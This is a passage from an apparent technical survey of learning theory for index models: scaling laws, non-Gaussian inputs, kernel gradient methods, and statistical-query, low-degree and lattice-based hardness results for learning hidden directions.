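The last row comes from setting the losses due to time and width equal, which gives t = N^β. Ren and colleagues compared it with simulations of gradient descent on the expected loss, using d = 2,048 and 1,024 hidden directions, with the link He₄ and β = 0.8. The measured slope was slightly steeper than the predicted −1/3, which they attribute to the finite number of directions.

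Their proof depends on the squared loss. For the link He₄, a neuron goes to the direction with the largest a_j·m_j², so it goes to a direction of strength 0.01 instead of one of strength 1 only if its starting overlap with the weaker direction is more than ten times as large as with the stronger one. Under the correlation loss, the strong direction keeps attracting neurons even after it has been fitted, and an earlier analysis needed a number of neurons exponential in 1/a_r, where a_r is the smallest strength. Under the squared loss, a direction stops attracting neurons once it is fitted, so slightly more neurons than directions are enough. The number of examples needed is d^(p−1) times a polynomial in r, with the same power of d as for one-pass SGD on a single direction. The theorem covers r up to a small power of d and assumes that training starts from tiny weights.

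The quadratic case is harder to prove because the directions interact even while the overlaps are small. The overlaps of all neurons with all directions form a matrix that obeys a Riccati equation, a differential equation with a quadratic term. A larger starting matrix gives a larger solution at every later time, so Ben Arous and colleagues bound the true matrix between two diagonal ones, in which each direction evolves separately. The gap between these bounds vanishes as d grows. In the version with finite data, SGD keeps the weight vectors perpendicular to each other, which prevents them from collapsing onto the strongest direction.

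For β > 1/2, this takes a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithms, for a fixed number of neurons. For β < 1/2, the weak directions account for most of the loss, so the learner has to find a constant fraction of the r directions, which takes about d·r^(1+β) examples. With d = 1,000, r = 100 and β = 0.25, that is about 316,000 examples, compared with d², or one million, for lazy training. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that d·r examples are enough. They have proved this, up to logarithms, for the case where all strengths are equal.

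The jumps in the quadratic case are sharp only when log d is large. When d = 1,000, an overlap that grows exponentially at rate a from 1/√d takes about 3.5/a to reach 1, and it spends two thirds of that time between 0.1 and 1. At realistic dimensions, each jump therefore starts before the previous one has finished, which smooths the loss further.

These theorems show that the total can change smoothly even when the parts are learned abruptly. They do not explain why strengths in real tasks would follow a power law, since β is an assumption and every exponent in the table follows from it.

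### Jumps that come from the data

Part of this staircase would remain even with unlimited computing time. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, asked what an ideal learner could recover from n noisy examples when the number of hidden directions is proportional to d. This learner knows the activation and the strengths, and averages over all weight vectors that are consistent with the data. Scale the strengths so that their squares add up to 1. Direction j is then recoverable only if

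(n/d)·a_j²/(Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation, where Δ is the variance of the label noise and ε is the learner's current error. Directions not yet learned act as extra noise, so each one that the learner finds makes the next slightly easier. When the activation has no degree-2 Hermite term, the overlap with each direction jumps from zero to a positive value as n crosses its threshold.

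For β > 1/2, the number of directions the ideal learner can recover grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)), and its error falls as n^(−(2β−1)/(2β)). The error of one-pass SGD with the best step size falls as the same power of n. However, the ideal learner needs about d·j^(2β) examples to find direction j, while the bound for SGD has d^(p−1) in place of d and also includes a polynomial in r. Once n passes about d·r^(2β), the ideal learner has found every direction, and its error falls as 1/n.

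The derivation is a heuristic from statistical physics. It agrees with Monte Carlo simulations at dimensions of a few hundred, but those simulations started with the recoverable directions already in place, so they test how much can in principle be learned from the data and not whether an algorithm can learn it.

Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary networks with Adam, a common variant of SGD, on a fixed data set with d = 200 and 100 hidden directions. The test error was lowest when the width was close to the number of recoverable directions. It rose at larger widths because the extra neurons fitted noise, whereas in the one-pass formulas above extra neurons never raise the loss. At the best width, the trained networks followed the predicted powers of n, except for a small gap at the weakest directions. That gap could come from the training procedure or from a real computational barrier.

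## What changes when the inputs are not Gaussian?

Most of the arguments so far rely on two properties of Gaussian inputs, as Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig point out in *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* (2023). The distribution looks the same in every direction, and all its projections are Gaussian. The symmetry makes the expected loss of a neuron depend only on its overlap m with the hidden direction, and the Gaussian projections make the degree-k term of the loss exactly m^k. Stein's lemma and the Hermite tensors need the Gaussian density itself, and score functions can replace them only if the learner knows the input density.

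### Sorting functions by frequency

Suppose x is no longer Gaussian but rotating it still leaves its distribution unchanged. Then its length |x| and direction x̂ = x/|x| are independent, and x̂ is uniform on the unit sphere. In *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues argue that this symmetry, rather than the Gaussian shape, determines how hard it is to find w. They replace Hermite polynomials with *spherical harmonics*, which sort the functions on a sphere by frequency.

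On a circle, the harmonics of degree ℓ are the waves cos(ℓθ) and sin(ℓθ). Rotating the circle turns each wave into a mixture of these two. In d dimensions, the harmonics of degree ℓ are the degree-ℓ polynomials on the sphere that are orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree. The degree-1 harmonics are the coordinates of x̂ and their linear combinations, while degree 2 includes products such as x̂₁x̂₂ and differences such as x̂₁² − x̂₂². Rotations again mix only harmonics of the same degree, so an algorithm that treats all directions alike can work on each degree separately. Degree ℓ has about d^ℓ/ℓ! independent harmonics. For d = 1,000, there are 1,000 of degree 1 and about 167 million of degree 3.

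The harmonics that depend only on the projection t = w·x̂ are close relatives of the Hermite polynomials. Up to scale, the first three are

t, t² − 1/d and t³ − 3t/(d + 2).

Let Q_ℓ be the polynomial of degree ℓ in this list, scaled to have mean square 1. The signal strength S_ℓ is the mean square of E[Q_ℓ(w·x̂) | y, |x|], the average of Q_ℓ given the label y and the length |x|. It lies between 0 and 1 and has the same role as λ² did for the generative exponent p*, but it can shrink as d grows.

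Joshi and colleagues proved lower bounds of about d^(ℓ/2)/S_ℓ examples and d^ℓ/S_ℓ operations for an algorithm restricted to degree ℓ ≥ 2. The learner can choose the degree, so the overall bounds are the smallest values over all ℓ. The bound on examples holds for low-degree polynomials of the data and the bound on time holds for statistical-query algorithms, so neither rules out every fast algorithm. The table lists methods that match these bounds.

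| Degree | Method with the fewest examples | Fastest method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | weighted average of x̂: max(d, √d/S₁) examples, d operations for each | the same |
| 2 | leading eigenvector: d/S₂ examples, (d²/S₂)·log d operations | the same |
| 3 or more | tensor unfolding: d^(ℓ/2)/S_ℓ examples, (d^(ℓ+1)/S_ℓ)·log d operations | one-pass SGD: d^(ℓ−1)/S_ℓ examples, d^ℓ/S_ℓ operations |

Every method first transforms the labels, and the transformation may also use the length of x. The unfolding method then averages the transformed label times a tensor built from x̂. This tensor has zero partial trace, so the partial trace method, which takes less computation, cannot replace unfolding here. For even ℓ, unfolding the tensor into a square matrix attains both bounds, up to logarithmic factors. It is an open question whether a single method can attain both for odd ℓ ≥ 3.

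### Why the length of x matters

A Gaussian input has length close to √d, or about 31.6 ± 0.7 for d = 1,000. The length is independent of the direction, so on its own it carries no information about w, but the fast and slow methods differ in how they use it.

Take a link with p* = 3, whose signal comes from He₃(w·x). With t = w·x̂, rearranging gives

He₃(w·x) = |x|³·(t³ − 3t/(d + 2)) + (3/(d + 2))·(|x|² − d − 2)·(w·x).

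The part before the plus sign has degree 3 on the sphere, and the part after it has degree 1. The degree-1 part accounts for only 3/(d + 2) of the mean square, or 0.3% for d = 1,000, but a learner that uses it searches among 1,000 harmonics instead of 167 million. The smaller space exactly offsets the weaker signal in the number of examples needed, and the search takes much less computation.

He₃(w·x) tends to rise with w·x among long inputs and fall among short ones, and over all inputs the two tendencies cancel. The partial trace of the Hermite tensor weights each example by |x|² − d − 2, which is positive for long inputs and negative for short ones, so the two tendencies add up instead.

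For general p*, the signal strength S_ℓ is about d^(−(p*−ℓ)/2) at every degree ℓ ≤ p* with the same parity as p*. Learning at any of these degrees takes d^(p*/2) examples. The time bound is d^((p*+ℓ)/2), which is smallest at degree 1 when p* is odd and degree 2 when p* is even. Up to a logarithmic factor, the partial trace takes no more than the d^(p*/2+1) operations required to read the data.

If the learner has access only to the direction x̂, the strength falls to d^(−(p*−ℓ)), and the time bound becomes d^(p*) at each of these degrees. The table shows the bounds for p* = 4 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

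| Method | Uses the length | Examples | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial trace | yes | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Unfolding into a square matrix | no | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| One-pass SGD | no | 10⁹ | 10¹² |

Practitioners often rescale inputs to length one before training. Here, rescaling raises the number of examples needed for smoothing or the partial trace from d^(p*/2) to d^(p*−1). When p* is 1 or 2, as for every polynomial link, rescaling does not change the powers of d. If the learner uses the labels without transforming them, the information exponent p replaces p*, so rescaling raises the number of examples needed for links such as He₃ and He₄.

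One-pass SGD has access to each input's length, but Joshi and colleagues calculate that it hardly uses it. For p* = 3, the expected correlation between neuron and labels is proportional to m³, which splits into a degree-3 part, m³ − 3m/(d + 2), and a degree-1 part, 3m/(d + 2). The degree-3 part dominates once the overlap is well above 1/√d, and replacing each input's length with an independent random draw would then leave the dynamics essentially unchanged. The d^(p*) time bound should therefore apply to SGD, which attains it by using d operations on each of d^(p*−1) examples. This argument is informal, but it explains why SGD is slow without invoking spurious maxima.

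Smoothing averages the loss over neighbours at radius λ, which multiplies its degree-ℓ part by about λ^(−ℓ), so higher-degree parts shrink more. At m = 0.1 and d = 1,000, the degree-3 part is 0.0007 and the degree-1 part is 0.0003 before smoothing. Smoothing with λ = d^(1/4) ≈ 5.6 reduces them to 0.000004 and 0.00005, so the gradient comes mainly from the degree-1 part, which depends on the length.

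### When saving examples costs time

For a single hidden direction and Gaussian inputs, the partial trace is close to optimal in both examples and time. Other symmetric inputs can force a choice between using fewer examples and taking less time. Joshi and colleagues construct a case with inputs of length one, where the label nearly always comes from a link with p* = 10, but with probability 1/d² it comes from a link with p* = 4. Unfolding at degree 10 uses the common link and needs d⁵ examples and d¹⁰ operations. Unfolding at degree 4 uses the rare link, whose signal strength is smaller by a factor of d⁴, so it needs d⁶ examples but only d⁸ operations. They conjecture that no algorithm achieves both d⁵ examples and d⁸ operations.

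With several hidden directions, the choice of harmonic degree affects the order in which a learner finds them. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz extend the bounds to this setting. At each step, the learner conditions on the directions found so far and picks a harmonic degree for the rest. The exponent for the whole task is the *sample-leap* if the learner always picks the degree that needs the fewest examples, and the *query-leap* if it always picks the fastest.

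The two can lead through different subspaces. In one example, the label is usually a noisy parity of eight directions, but with probability d^(−3/2), or about one in 32,000 for d = 1,000, it is a parity of four directions. The parities share two directions, so the label depends on ten in total.

| Order | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total examples | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare parity first | four directions, d⁵ examples | remaining six, d³ examples | d⁵ | d⁷ |
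| Common parity first | eight directions, d⁴ examples | remaining two, d⁴ examples | d⁴ | d⁸ |

Starting with the common parity reduces the data needed by a factor of d but increases the running time by the same factor. Both totals match the lower bounds up to logarithms, which suggests that no fast algorithm achieves both the smaller data requirement and the shorter running time.

The length of the input does not help in learning a parity. On the sphere, the product z₁z₂z₃ of three perpendicular projections is a harmonic of degree 3 with no lower-degree part, so the partial trace of its tensor is zero. The learner therefore has to unfold the tensor, which takes about d^r operations for a parity of r directions when r is even, and √d times as many when r is odd. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz reach this running time by making the unfolded matrix as close to square as possible. For r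 = 4 they use a d² × d² matrix, where Damian and colleagues used a d × d³ one.

### Nearly Gaussian inputs

SGD needs few changes as long as the inputs are symmetric. Suppose that x is uniform on the sphere and the link is the degree-3 harmonic. The expected correlation is proportional to m³ − 3m/(d + 2) instead of m³, where m is the overlap. It falls until m reaches about 1/√d and then rises. At d = 1,000, SGD therefore climbs only if it starts with an overlap above 0.032, as about one random start in six does, and otherwise stays near the equator. Bruna and colleagues proved that for general symmetric inputs and reasonably smooth links, any such dip lies within a band of width about 1/√d around the equator. From a start outside the band, SGD needs essentially as many examples as with Gaussian inputs.

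When the input distribution is not rotationally symmetric, the result can depend on the direction of w. Let the coordinates of x be independent random signs, which have the same mean and covariance as a standard Gaussian. If w is the first coordinate axis, the label x₁² is always 1, so phase retrieval is impossible. For y = z³, the average of y·x has coordinates 3w_i − 2w_i³ instead of 3w_i. With w = (0.6, 0.8), this average is (1.37, 1.38), which points almost along the diagonal instead of along w. But if w is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, the correction is below 0.1%. This is because a weighted sum of many independent numbers is close to Gaussian when no single weight dominates, by the central limit theorem.

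The loss depends on x only through the two projections u·x and w·x. Bruna and colleagues therefore measure how far each two-dimensional projection of the input distribution is from Gaussian. Their measure is the average distance that probability mass would have to move to make the projection Gaussian. If this distance is at most of order 1/√d for every plane, the gradient differs from the Gaussian one by about 1/√d, up to logarithms. At a random start, the signal is also about 1/√d when p = 2 but only 1/d when p = 3, so their guarantee does not extend beyond p = 2. The guarantee also requires a starting overlap about √(log d) times the typical value. The probability of such a start falls as a power of d, so the learner may need many restarts. Bruna and colleagues could not determine whether the restarts are necessary or the requirement comes from their proof.

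Random signs fail the condition, since their projection on an axis takes only two values. For independent coordinates, Bruna and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of

√(Σ u_i⁴) + √(Σ w_i⁴).

Each term is about 1/√d for a vector spread over all coordinates, and 1 for a coordinate axis. A random start and a random w are both spread out, but the weights could become concentrated on a few coordinates during training. SGD is conjectured to almost never reach such weights before it leaves the equator.

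### What universality covers

Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the weights do stay spread out for any number of steps proportional to d. From this they derived a *universality* result, meaning that the limiting behaviour of training does not depend on the details of the input distribution. They study one-pass SGD with a step size of order 1/d. As d grows, the inner products among the trained weight vectors and the true directions follow a differential equation. That equation is the same for all inputs with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. The theorem requires

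- starting weights and true directions whose coordinates are all at most d^(−1/2+ζ) for some ζ < 1/8, or about 0.07 for d = 1,000,
- a loss with three derivatives that grow no faster than a polynomial,
- enough finite moments of the inputs (24 for logistic regression).

It also covers classification of data from several clusters and two-layer networks of fixed width. Gheissari and Jagannath show that it fails in phase retrieval when training starts from weights aligned with a few coordinates.

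A second failure, which matters more for hidden directions, occurs near the equator, where the overlap is zero. When p is 2 or more, the equator is a fixed point of the differential equation, and a random start lies within about 1/√d of it. The equation therefore predicts only that the overlap stays near zero for any fixed multiple of d steps. How SGD escapes depends on corrections of size 1/√d, and Gheissari and Jagannath proved, using the link He₂ + He₃, that these corrections can differ between input distributions.

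A simpler calculation shows where such a correction comes from. Let y = z² − 1, let κ be the average cube of an input coordinate, and let every w_i be 1/√d. The average of y·x is then (κ/√d)·w, which is zero for Gaussian inputs. If each coordinate is an exponential random variable minus its mean, κ is 2, and at d = 1,000 the average has length 0.063. At the equator, this gives a steady push along w that is strong enough to matter when the starting overlap is about 0.03. Universality thus holds for the descent phase, but for p ≥ 2 SGD uses most of its examples in the search phase.

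The proof also assumes that the coordinates are independent, or independent within each cluster. This rules out images, where neighbouring pixels are similar. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that their near-linear guarantee for two-layer networks extends to non-Gaussian inputs, because projections onto spread-out directions are nearly Gaussian.

### Reading directions from the gradient of a fitted function

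Another family of methods starts from a fact that involves no input distribution at all. If f(x) = g(w₁·x, …, w_r·x), the chain rule makes the gradient of f at every point a combination of w₁, …, w_r. The matrix

E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ],

the *average gradient outer product*, therefore has all its non-zero eigenvalues inside the hidden subspace. Taking outer products prevents cancellation. For f = z³ − 3z and Gaussian inputs, the gradient averages to zero, but its outer product averages to 18·wwᵀ.

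The catch is that the learner does not know f, and estimating its gradient in high dimension is usually as hard as estimating f. Statisticians have worked on estimators of this kind since at least 1989. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, showed that a poor estimate of f can be good enough. Their method has three steps:

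1. Fit the labels by kernel ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs and penalises complicated fits.
2. Compute the gradient of the fitted function at each training input, and average the outer products.
3. Take the r leading eigenvectors.

From slightly more than d^ℓ examples, kernel regression learns only the part of the target up to degree ℓ. If that part already depends on all r directions, the eigenvectors recover the hidden subspace. For example, the target z + He₄(z)/√24 has half its variance in degree 4, so kernel regression needs about d⁴ examples to predict it accurately, or 10¹² for d = 1,000. The eigenvectors recover the direction from slightly more than d examples, because the linear term z already depends on it.

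The theorem assumes inputs with random-sign coordinates, a polynomial link and a hidden subspace that does not concentrate on a few coordinates. For one direction w and n = d^(ℓ+1/2) samples, no squared coordinate w_i² may exceed about d^(−3/8), or 0.075 for d = 1,000. In experiments with d = 100, the angle to the true subspace became small while the test error was still large. Zhu and colleagues also tested hidden directions with only about four non-zero coordinates, and their results suggest that the method works beyond the theorem's conditions.

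*Recursive Feature Machines* use the estimated matrix to rescale the inputs, fit the kernel again and repeat. Zhu and colleagues proved that one such update stretches the hidden directions relative to all others by a factor that grows with d. In their experiments, further rounds improved both the subspace and the predictions. The number of examples the second fit needs is still only conjectured.

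The method needs more examples than the best alternatives. For instance, the link z³ − 3z has no Hermite terms below degree 3, so the theorem guarantees recovery of its direction only with more than d³ examples. With Gaussian inputs, methods that use the partial trace or transformed labels need far fewer.

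## Which limits are proved, and for which algorithms?

When the generative exponent p* is above 2, the best known fast methods need about d^(p*/2) examples, while exhaustive search needs about d. Nobody has proved that every fast method needs that many. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz point out that such a proof would imply P ≠ NP. Checking a candidate direction against the data is fast, so if P equalled NP, a good direction could also be found quickly. Theorists therefore prove limits for restricted classes of algorithms.

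### Correlational queries

The narrowest class of algorithms uses the labels only through noisy averages of y·h(x). The learner picks a function h with mean square 1 and receives E[y·h(x)] with an error of at most τ, the *tolerance*, chosen by an adversary. Gradients of the squared loss fit this description, because differentiating (f(x) − y)² gives −2y·∇f(x) plus a term that doesn't depend on y.

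Suppose the link has mean 0 and mean square 1. If two candidate directions have a small overlap m, the correlation between their labels is about m^p, up to a constant factor. Random directions have overlaps of about 1/√d, so their labels have a correlation of about d^(−p/2), or 0.00003 for p = 3 and d = 1,000. The candidate directions therefore give a huge set of nearly perpendicular functions, so no single h can correlate noticeably with many of them.

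To make this precise, let ε be the largest correlation between any two candidates, and suppose h has a correlation above τ with q of them. The sum of these q label functions has a mean square of at most q + q²ε, and its correlation with h is above qτ, so

τ² < 1/q + ε.

If τ² is at least 2ε, then q is below 2/τ². The adversary can answer 0 to every query, and each answer rules out at most 4/τ² candidates, counting both signs. If we let the overlaps exceed 1/√d by a logarithmic factor, the set can contain more candidates than any fixed power of d, so a polynomial number of queries cannot identify the direction.

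An average over n examples has a random error of about 1/√n, so theorists treat a tolerance of τ as a sample size of about 1/τ². *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) does this for a related problem. The condition τ² ≥ 2ε then becomes n ≤ ½·d^(p/2). Under this conversion, correlational methods need about d^(p/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors, and smoothed SGD succeeds with about that many.

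### General statistical queries

A learner that transforms the labels first is outside this class. The *statistical query* model, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s, includes such learners because it allows them to query E[φ(x, y)] for any bounded function φ.

The lower bound comes from the 2024 paper by Damian and colleagues. Instead of comparing label functions, they compare the whole distribution of (x, y) with a *null model* in which the labels have the same distribution but are independent of the inputs. For two directions with overlap m, the correlation becomes Σ_k λ_k²·m^k, where λ_k² is the strength of the best degree-k signal that any transformation of the labels can produce. The sum starts at k = p*, so p* takes the place of p. With d^a queries, a learner needs at least

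(c/λ²)·(d/a²)^(p*/2)

examples to reach an overlap clearly above 1/√d. Here c depends only on p*, and λ² is the strength at degree p*.

The theorem uses a tolerance that matches sampling error more closely than a fixed τ does. For a query with values between 0 and 1 and mean q, the allowed error is √(q(1 − q)/n) + 1/n. With n = 10,000, a query about an event of probability 0.01 has an error of at most 0.0011, while a fixed tolerance of 1/√n would allow 0.01. The difference matters for transformations that keep only a few large labels.

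### Low-degree polynomials

The third class consists of polynomials of degree at most D in all n·d input coordinates, with coefficients that can depend on the labels in any way. A polynomial's *advantage* in distinguishing real data from the null model is the difference between its averages on the two, divided by its standard deviation under the null model. Finding w is harder than detecting that some w exists, so a limit on detection also limits recovery.

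Damian and colleagues computed the largest possible advantage. For p* = 4, its square is

3·λ²·(n/d²) + 52.5·λ⁴·(n/d²)² + …

For the two-humped link z²e^(−z²), where λ² is about 0.23, the first term is 0.0007 when n = d = 1,000. The average of any low-degree polynomial then differs from its null value by at most about 3% of a standard deviation, although exhaustive search works with a number of examples proportional to d. For general p*, the advantage vanishes when n is smaller than d^(p*/2) by a factor of any fixed power of d.

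Evaluating a polynomial of degree D takes up to about d^D operations, ignoring constants in the exponent, and theorists use a degree slightly above log d as a stand-in for polynomial time. The limit on the sample size is d^(p*/2)/D^(p*/2−1), so the test becomes easier as D grows. For p* = 4, tripling the degree lowers the limit by a factor of 3, while tripling the exponent a in the query bound would lower it by a factor of 81. Damian and colleagues believe the low-degree trade-off is the accurate one because it matches the best algorithms for tensor PCA.

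The table gives the limits for three links at d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Every method needs at least about d examples.

| Class | Limit | z³ − 3z | He₄ | z²e^(−z²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational queries | d^(p/2) | 32,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Statistical queries | d^(p*/2) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Low-degree polynomials | d^(p*/2) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

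The partial trace method, applied to transformed labels, reaches the limits in the last two rows. Link functions like the one in the last row are rare, because almost every linear change of the inputs lowers the exponent to 2 or less. For non-Gaussian inputs, Joshi and colleagues refine these limits with a separate bound for each harmonic degree.

### From queries to gradient descent

Theorists often apply these limits to gradient descent because, with squared error and fresh examples at every step, each gradient is a noisy correlational query. If the learner reuses an example, the weights already depend on its label, so the function that multiplies the label does too, and the gradient is no longer a correlational query. Taking two steps on each batch can therefore beat the correlational limit for z³ − 3z.

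Even with fresh examples, sampling noise differs from adversarial noise, because an adversary can cancel any signal smaller than the tolerance, while sampling noise has mean zero and does not depend on the signal. Barzilai and Shamir illustrate the difference with a simple problem. The input is d random signs and the label equals one coordinate, so the learner only has to identify that coordinate. With d = 1,000 and 20 examples, the chance that at least one wrong coordinate agrees with all the labels is about 0.1%. SGD on a suitable small network also needs only about log d steps.

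Now suppose the learner asks for the average of a vector of length at most 1, and the answer can have an error of length up to τ. The natural query is y·x/√d, whose average has length 1/√d, so the adversary can return the zero vector if τ is at least 1/√d. Barzilai and Shamir proved that any method in this model needs at least ½τ²d queries. The number of samples actually needed is exponentially smaller than the polynomial in d that this bound suggests, because an adversarial error can put all its length in one coordinate, while sampling noise spreads over all of them.

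In tensor PCA at order 2, the data are noisy copies of the matrix wwᵀ. A query bound suggests that it takes d² samples to recover w, but gradient methods on the averaged matrix need only about d.

### A direct bound for SGD

The query bounds are too low for one-pass SGD on an index model. They don't rule out success with d^(p/2) examples, but SGD needs d^(p−1). Barzilai and Shamir proved this larger bound without using queries.

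Barzilai and Shamir turned the earlier heuristic into a theorem. Near the equator, the expected gradient is so weak that its total push along w takes about d^(p−1) steps to exceed the random pushes. The heuristic assumes that a few steps with unusually large gradients do not dominate the run. Barzilai and Shamir measure this by the *gradient condition number*, the largest possible squared gradient with respect to the neuron's input, divided by its average. They proved that this number stays bounded for two-layer networks with the correlation loss, Gaussian inputs, bounded labels and standard activations such as the ReLU. Their theorem then holds for step sizes up to about 1/√d. The theorem also covers deep networks and several hidden directions, but there they assume that the condition number stays bounded, and the first layer must be much narrower than d.

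The method also applies to links that change with d. Suppose the label is sin(u·x), where u has length √d. The information exponent is 1, but the link's mean slope is √d·e^(−d/2), which for d = 1,000 is far too small to detect with any realistic data set. Barzilai and Shamir proved that, for large d, the loss of a two-layer network stays almost exactly at its starting value for e^(d^(1/3)) steps, even if its neurons use a sine. For d = 1,000,000, that is about 10⁴³ steps.

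### Lattice methods beat the bounds when there is no noise

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, use a different kind of algorithm to learn such periodic links when the labels are exact. It recovers the direction behind a cosine from d + 1 examples in polynomial time.

Phase retrieval shows the idea in its simplest form. Take d = 2, with inputs x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0, 1) and x₃ = (1, 2), and suppose the labels reveal |w·x| = 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Only the signs are missing. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, and here x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ = 0. The three projections must satisfy the same equation, so

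±0.6 ± 1.6 ± 1.0 = 0.

The only solutions are 0.6 − 1.6 + 1.0 = 0 and its negative. The first gives w·x₁ = 0.6 and w·x₂ = −0.8, so w = (0.6, −0.8).

With d = 1,000 there are 2^1001 sign patterns, too many to try. Solving the equation means finding small whole-number coefficients, here 1 and −1, that make a weighted sum of known real numbers equal zero. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time by finding short vectors in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points. The same approach works for a cosine, where each label has an unknown sign and an unknown whole number of periods.

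The method needs extremely precise labels. The guarantee of Song and colleagues allows label errors of only about e^(−d³), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. They also proved that, if quantum computers cannot efficiently approximate the shortest vector in a worst-case lattice, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem when the errors are of size d^(−C), for any constant C, and the frequency of the cosine is at least 2√d. Lattice-based cryptography relies on the same assumption.

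Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, found a case where LLL beats a low-degree bound. The data are Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, where each point's coordinate is exactly 1 or −1. Low-degree polynomials need about d² points to find this direction. For d = 1,000, that is a million points, while LLL needs 1,001. The advantage disappears if those coordinates are off by even a small random amount.

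### What about all other fast algorithms?

Exceptions like these led theorists to restrict the low-degree method to noisy problems. Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that no polynomial-time test succeeds when low-degree polynomials have only a bounded advantage, the problem is sufficiently symmetric, and random noise replaces a fixed fraction of the data. Mao disproved this conjecture in July 2026 in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*.

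Mao's counterexample is a random graph. Any small enough set of its possible edges looks exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials have zero advantage. But the edges come from a hidden polynomial over the numbers 0 and 1, and a test can detect this structure by multiplying rows of a small part of the graph's matrix and computing the rank of the result. The test still works after noise replaces a small fixed fraction of the edges. The construction extends to tensors and to Gaussian data.

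The theorems about polynomials still hold, but we can no longer use a general conjecture to extend their hardness results to all fast algorithms. Mao suggests excluding detectable algebraic structure by adding a condition to the conjecture, but no one has found a natural condition that does this. Index models with a smooth link and noisy labels have no obvious structure of this kind, which doesn't prove that the d^(p*/2) limit holds for them but is a reason to expect it.

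Some results cover every polynomial-time algorithm, but they rely on unproved assumptions. Mondelli and Montanari's limit for wide networks assumes that random tensors are hard to decompose. According to Das and Schramm, Brennan and Bresler showed in 2020 that fast recovery in tensor PCA is impossible below d^(k/2) samples if it is hard to find a *planted clique* in a random hypergraph. A planted clique is a group of vertices that someone has fully connected. The lattice result of Song and colleagues concerns links that oscillate faster as d grows, so it does not cover a fixed link such as z²e^(−z²).

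Assumptions of this sort can fail. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results based on it survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. None of the limits in this section depends on the refuted hypothesis. Lattice assumptions are still in use, for example in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026). In the same month, Szwagier and colleagues described the gap for tensor PCA as still open.

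### Heavy noise can open a gap when p* is 2

For links with p* = 2, exhaustive search and fast methods both need a number of examples proportional to d, but the constants can be very different when the labels are noisy. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues study this in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*. Their labels are

y = √s·σ(z) + ξ,

where σ is an even link, ξ is Gaussian noise of variance 1 and s is the signal-to-noise ratio. The *noise sensitivity exponent* β* is the smallest power β for which E[σ(z)^β·(z² − 1)] is not zero.

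To see why powers of the link matter, transform the label by a smooth function T and expand in the small shift √s·σ(z):

E[T(y) | z] = T₀ + T₁·√s·σ(z) + T₂·s·σ(z)² + …

The numbers T₀, T₁, T₂ depend only on T and the noise. A matrix method needs a term that correlates with z² − 1, and the first such term has size s^(β*/2). The number of examples required scales as one over the square of that size, so it is about d/s^(β*). The query bound of Damian and colleagues gives the same power of s, since its λ² shrinks as s^(β*).

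β* is 1 for the link z². It is 2 for He₄, because He₄ has no degree-2 term but its square contains 96·He₂. Exhaustive search needs at most about d/s examples for either link. Ignoring constants, fast methods therefore need about 100d examples for z² and 10,000d for He₄ at s = 0.01. The proof covers approximate message passing, which is optimal among iterative methods that use only first-order information. Defilippis and colleagues checked that β* is at most 2 for every polynomial of degree below 20. Larger values exist but usually require fine-tuned links, and β* is infinite when p* is above 2.

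The same exponent appears without label noise when the label is a sum of r similar terms, one for each hidden direction. To a learner looking for one direction, the other r − 1 terms act as noise, so s is about 1/r. For large r, exhaustive search can separate the directions with about r·d examples. For even activations, message passing needs about r^(β*)·d examples. With r = 100 and the activation He₄, message passing needs about 10,000 examples per dimension, compared with about 100 for exhaustive search.
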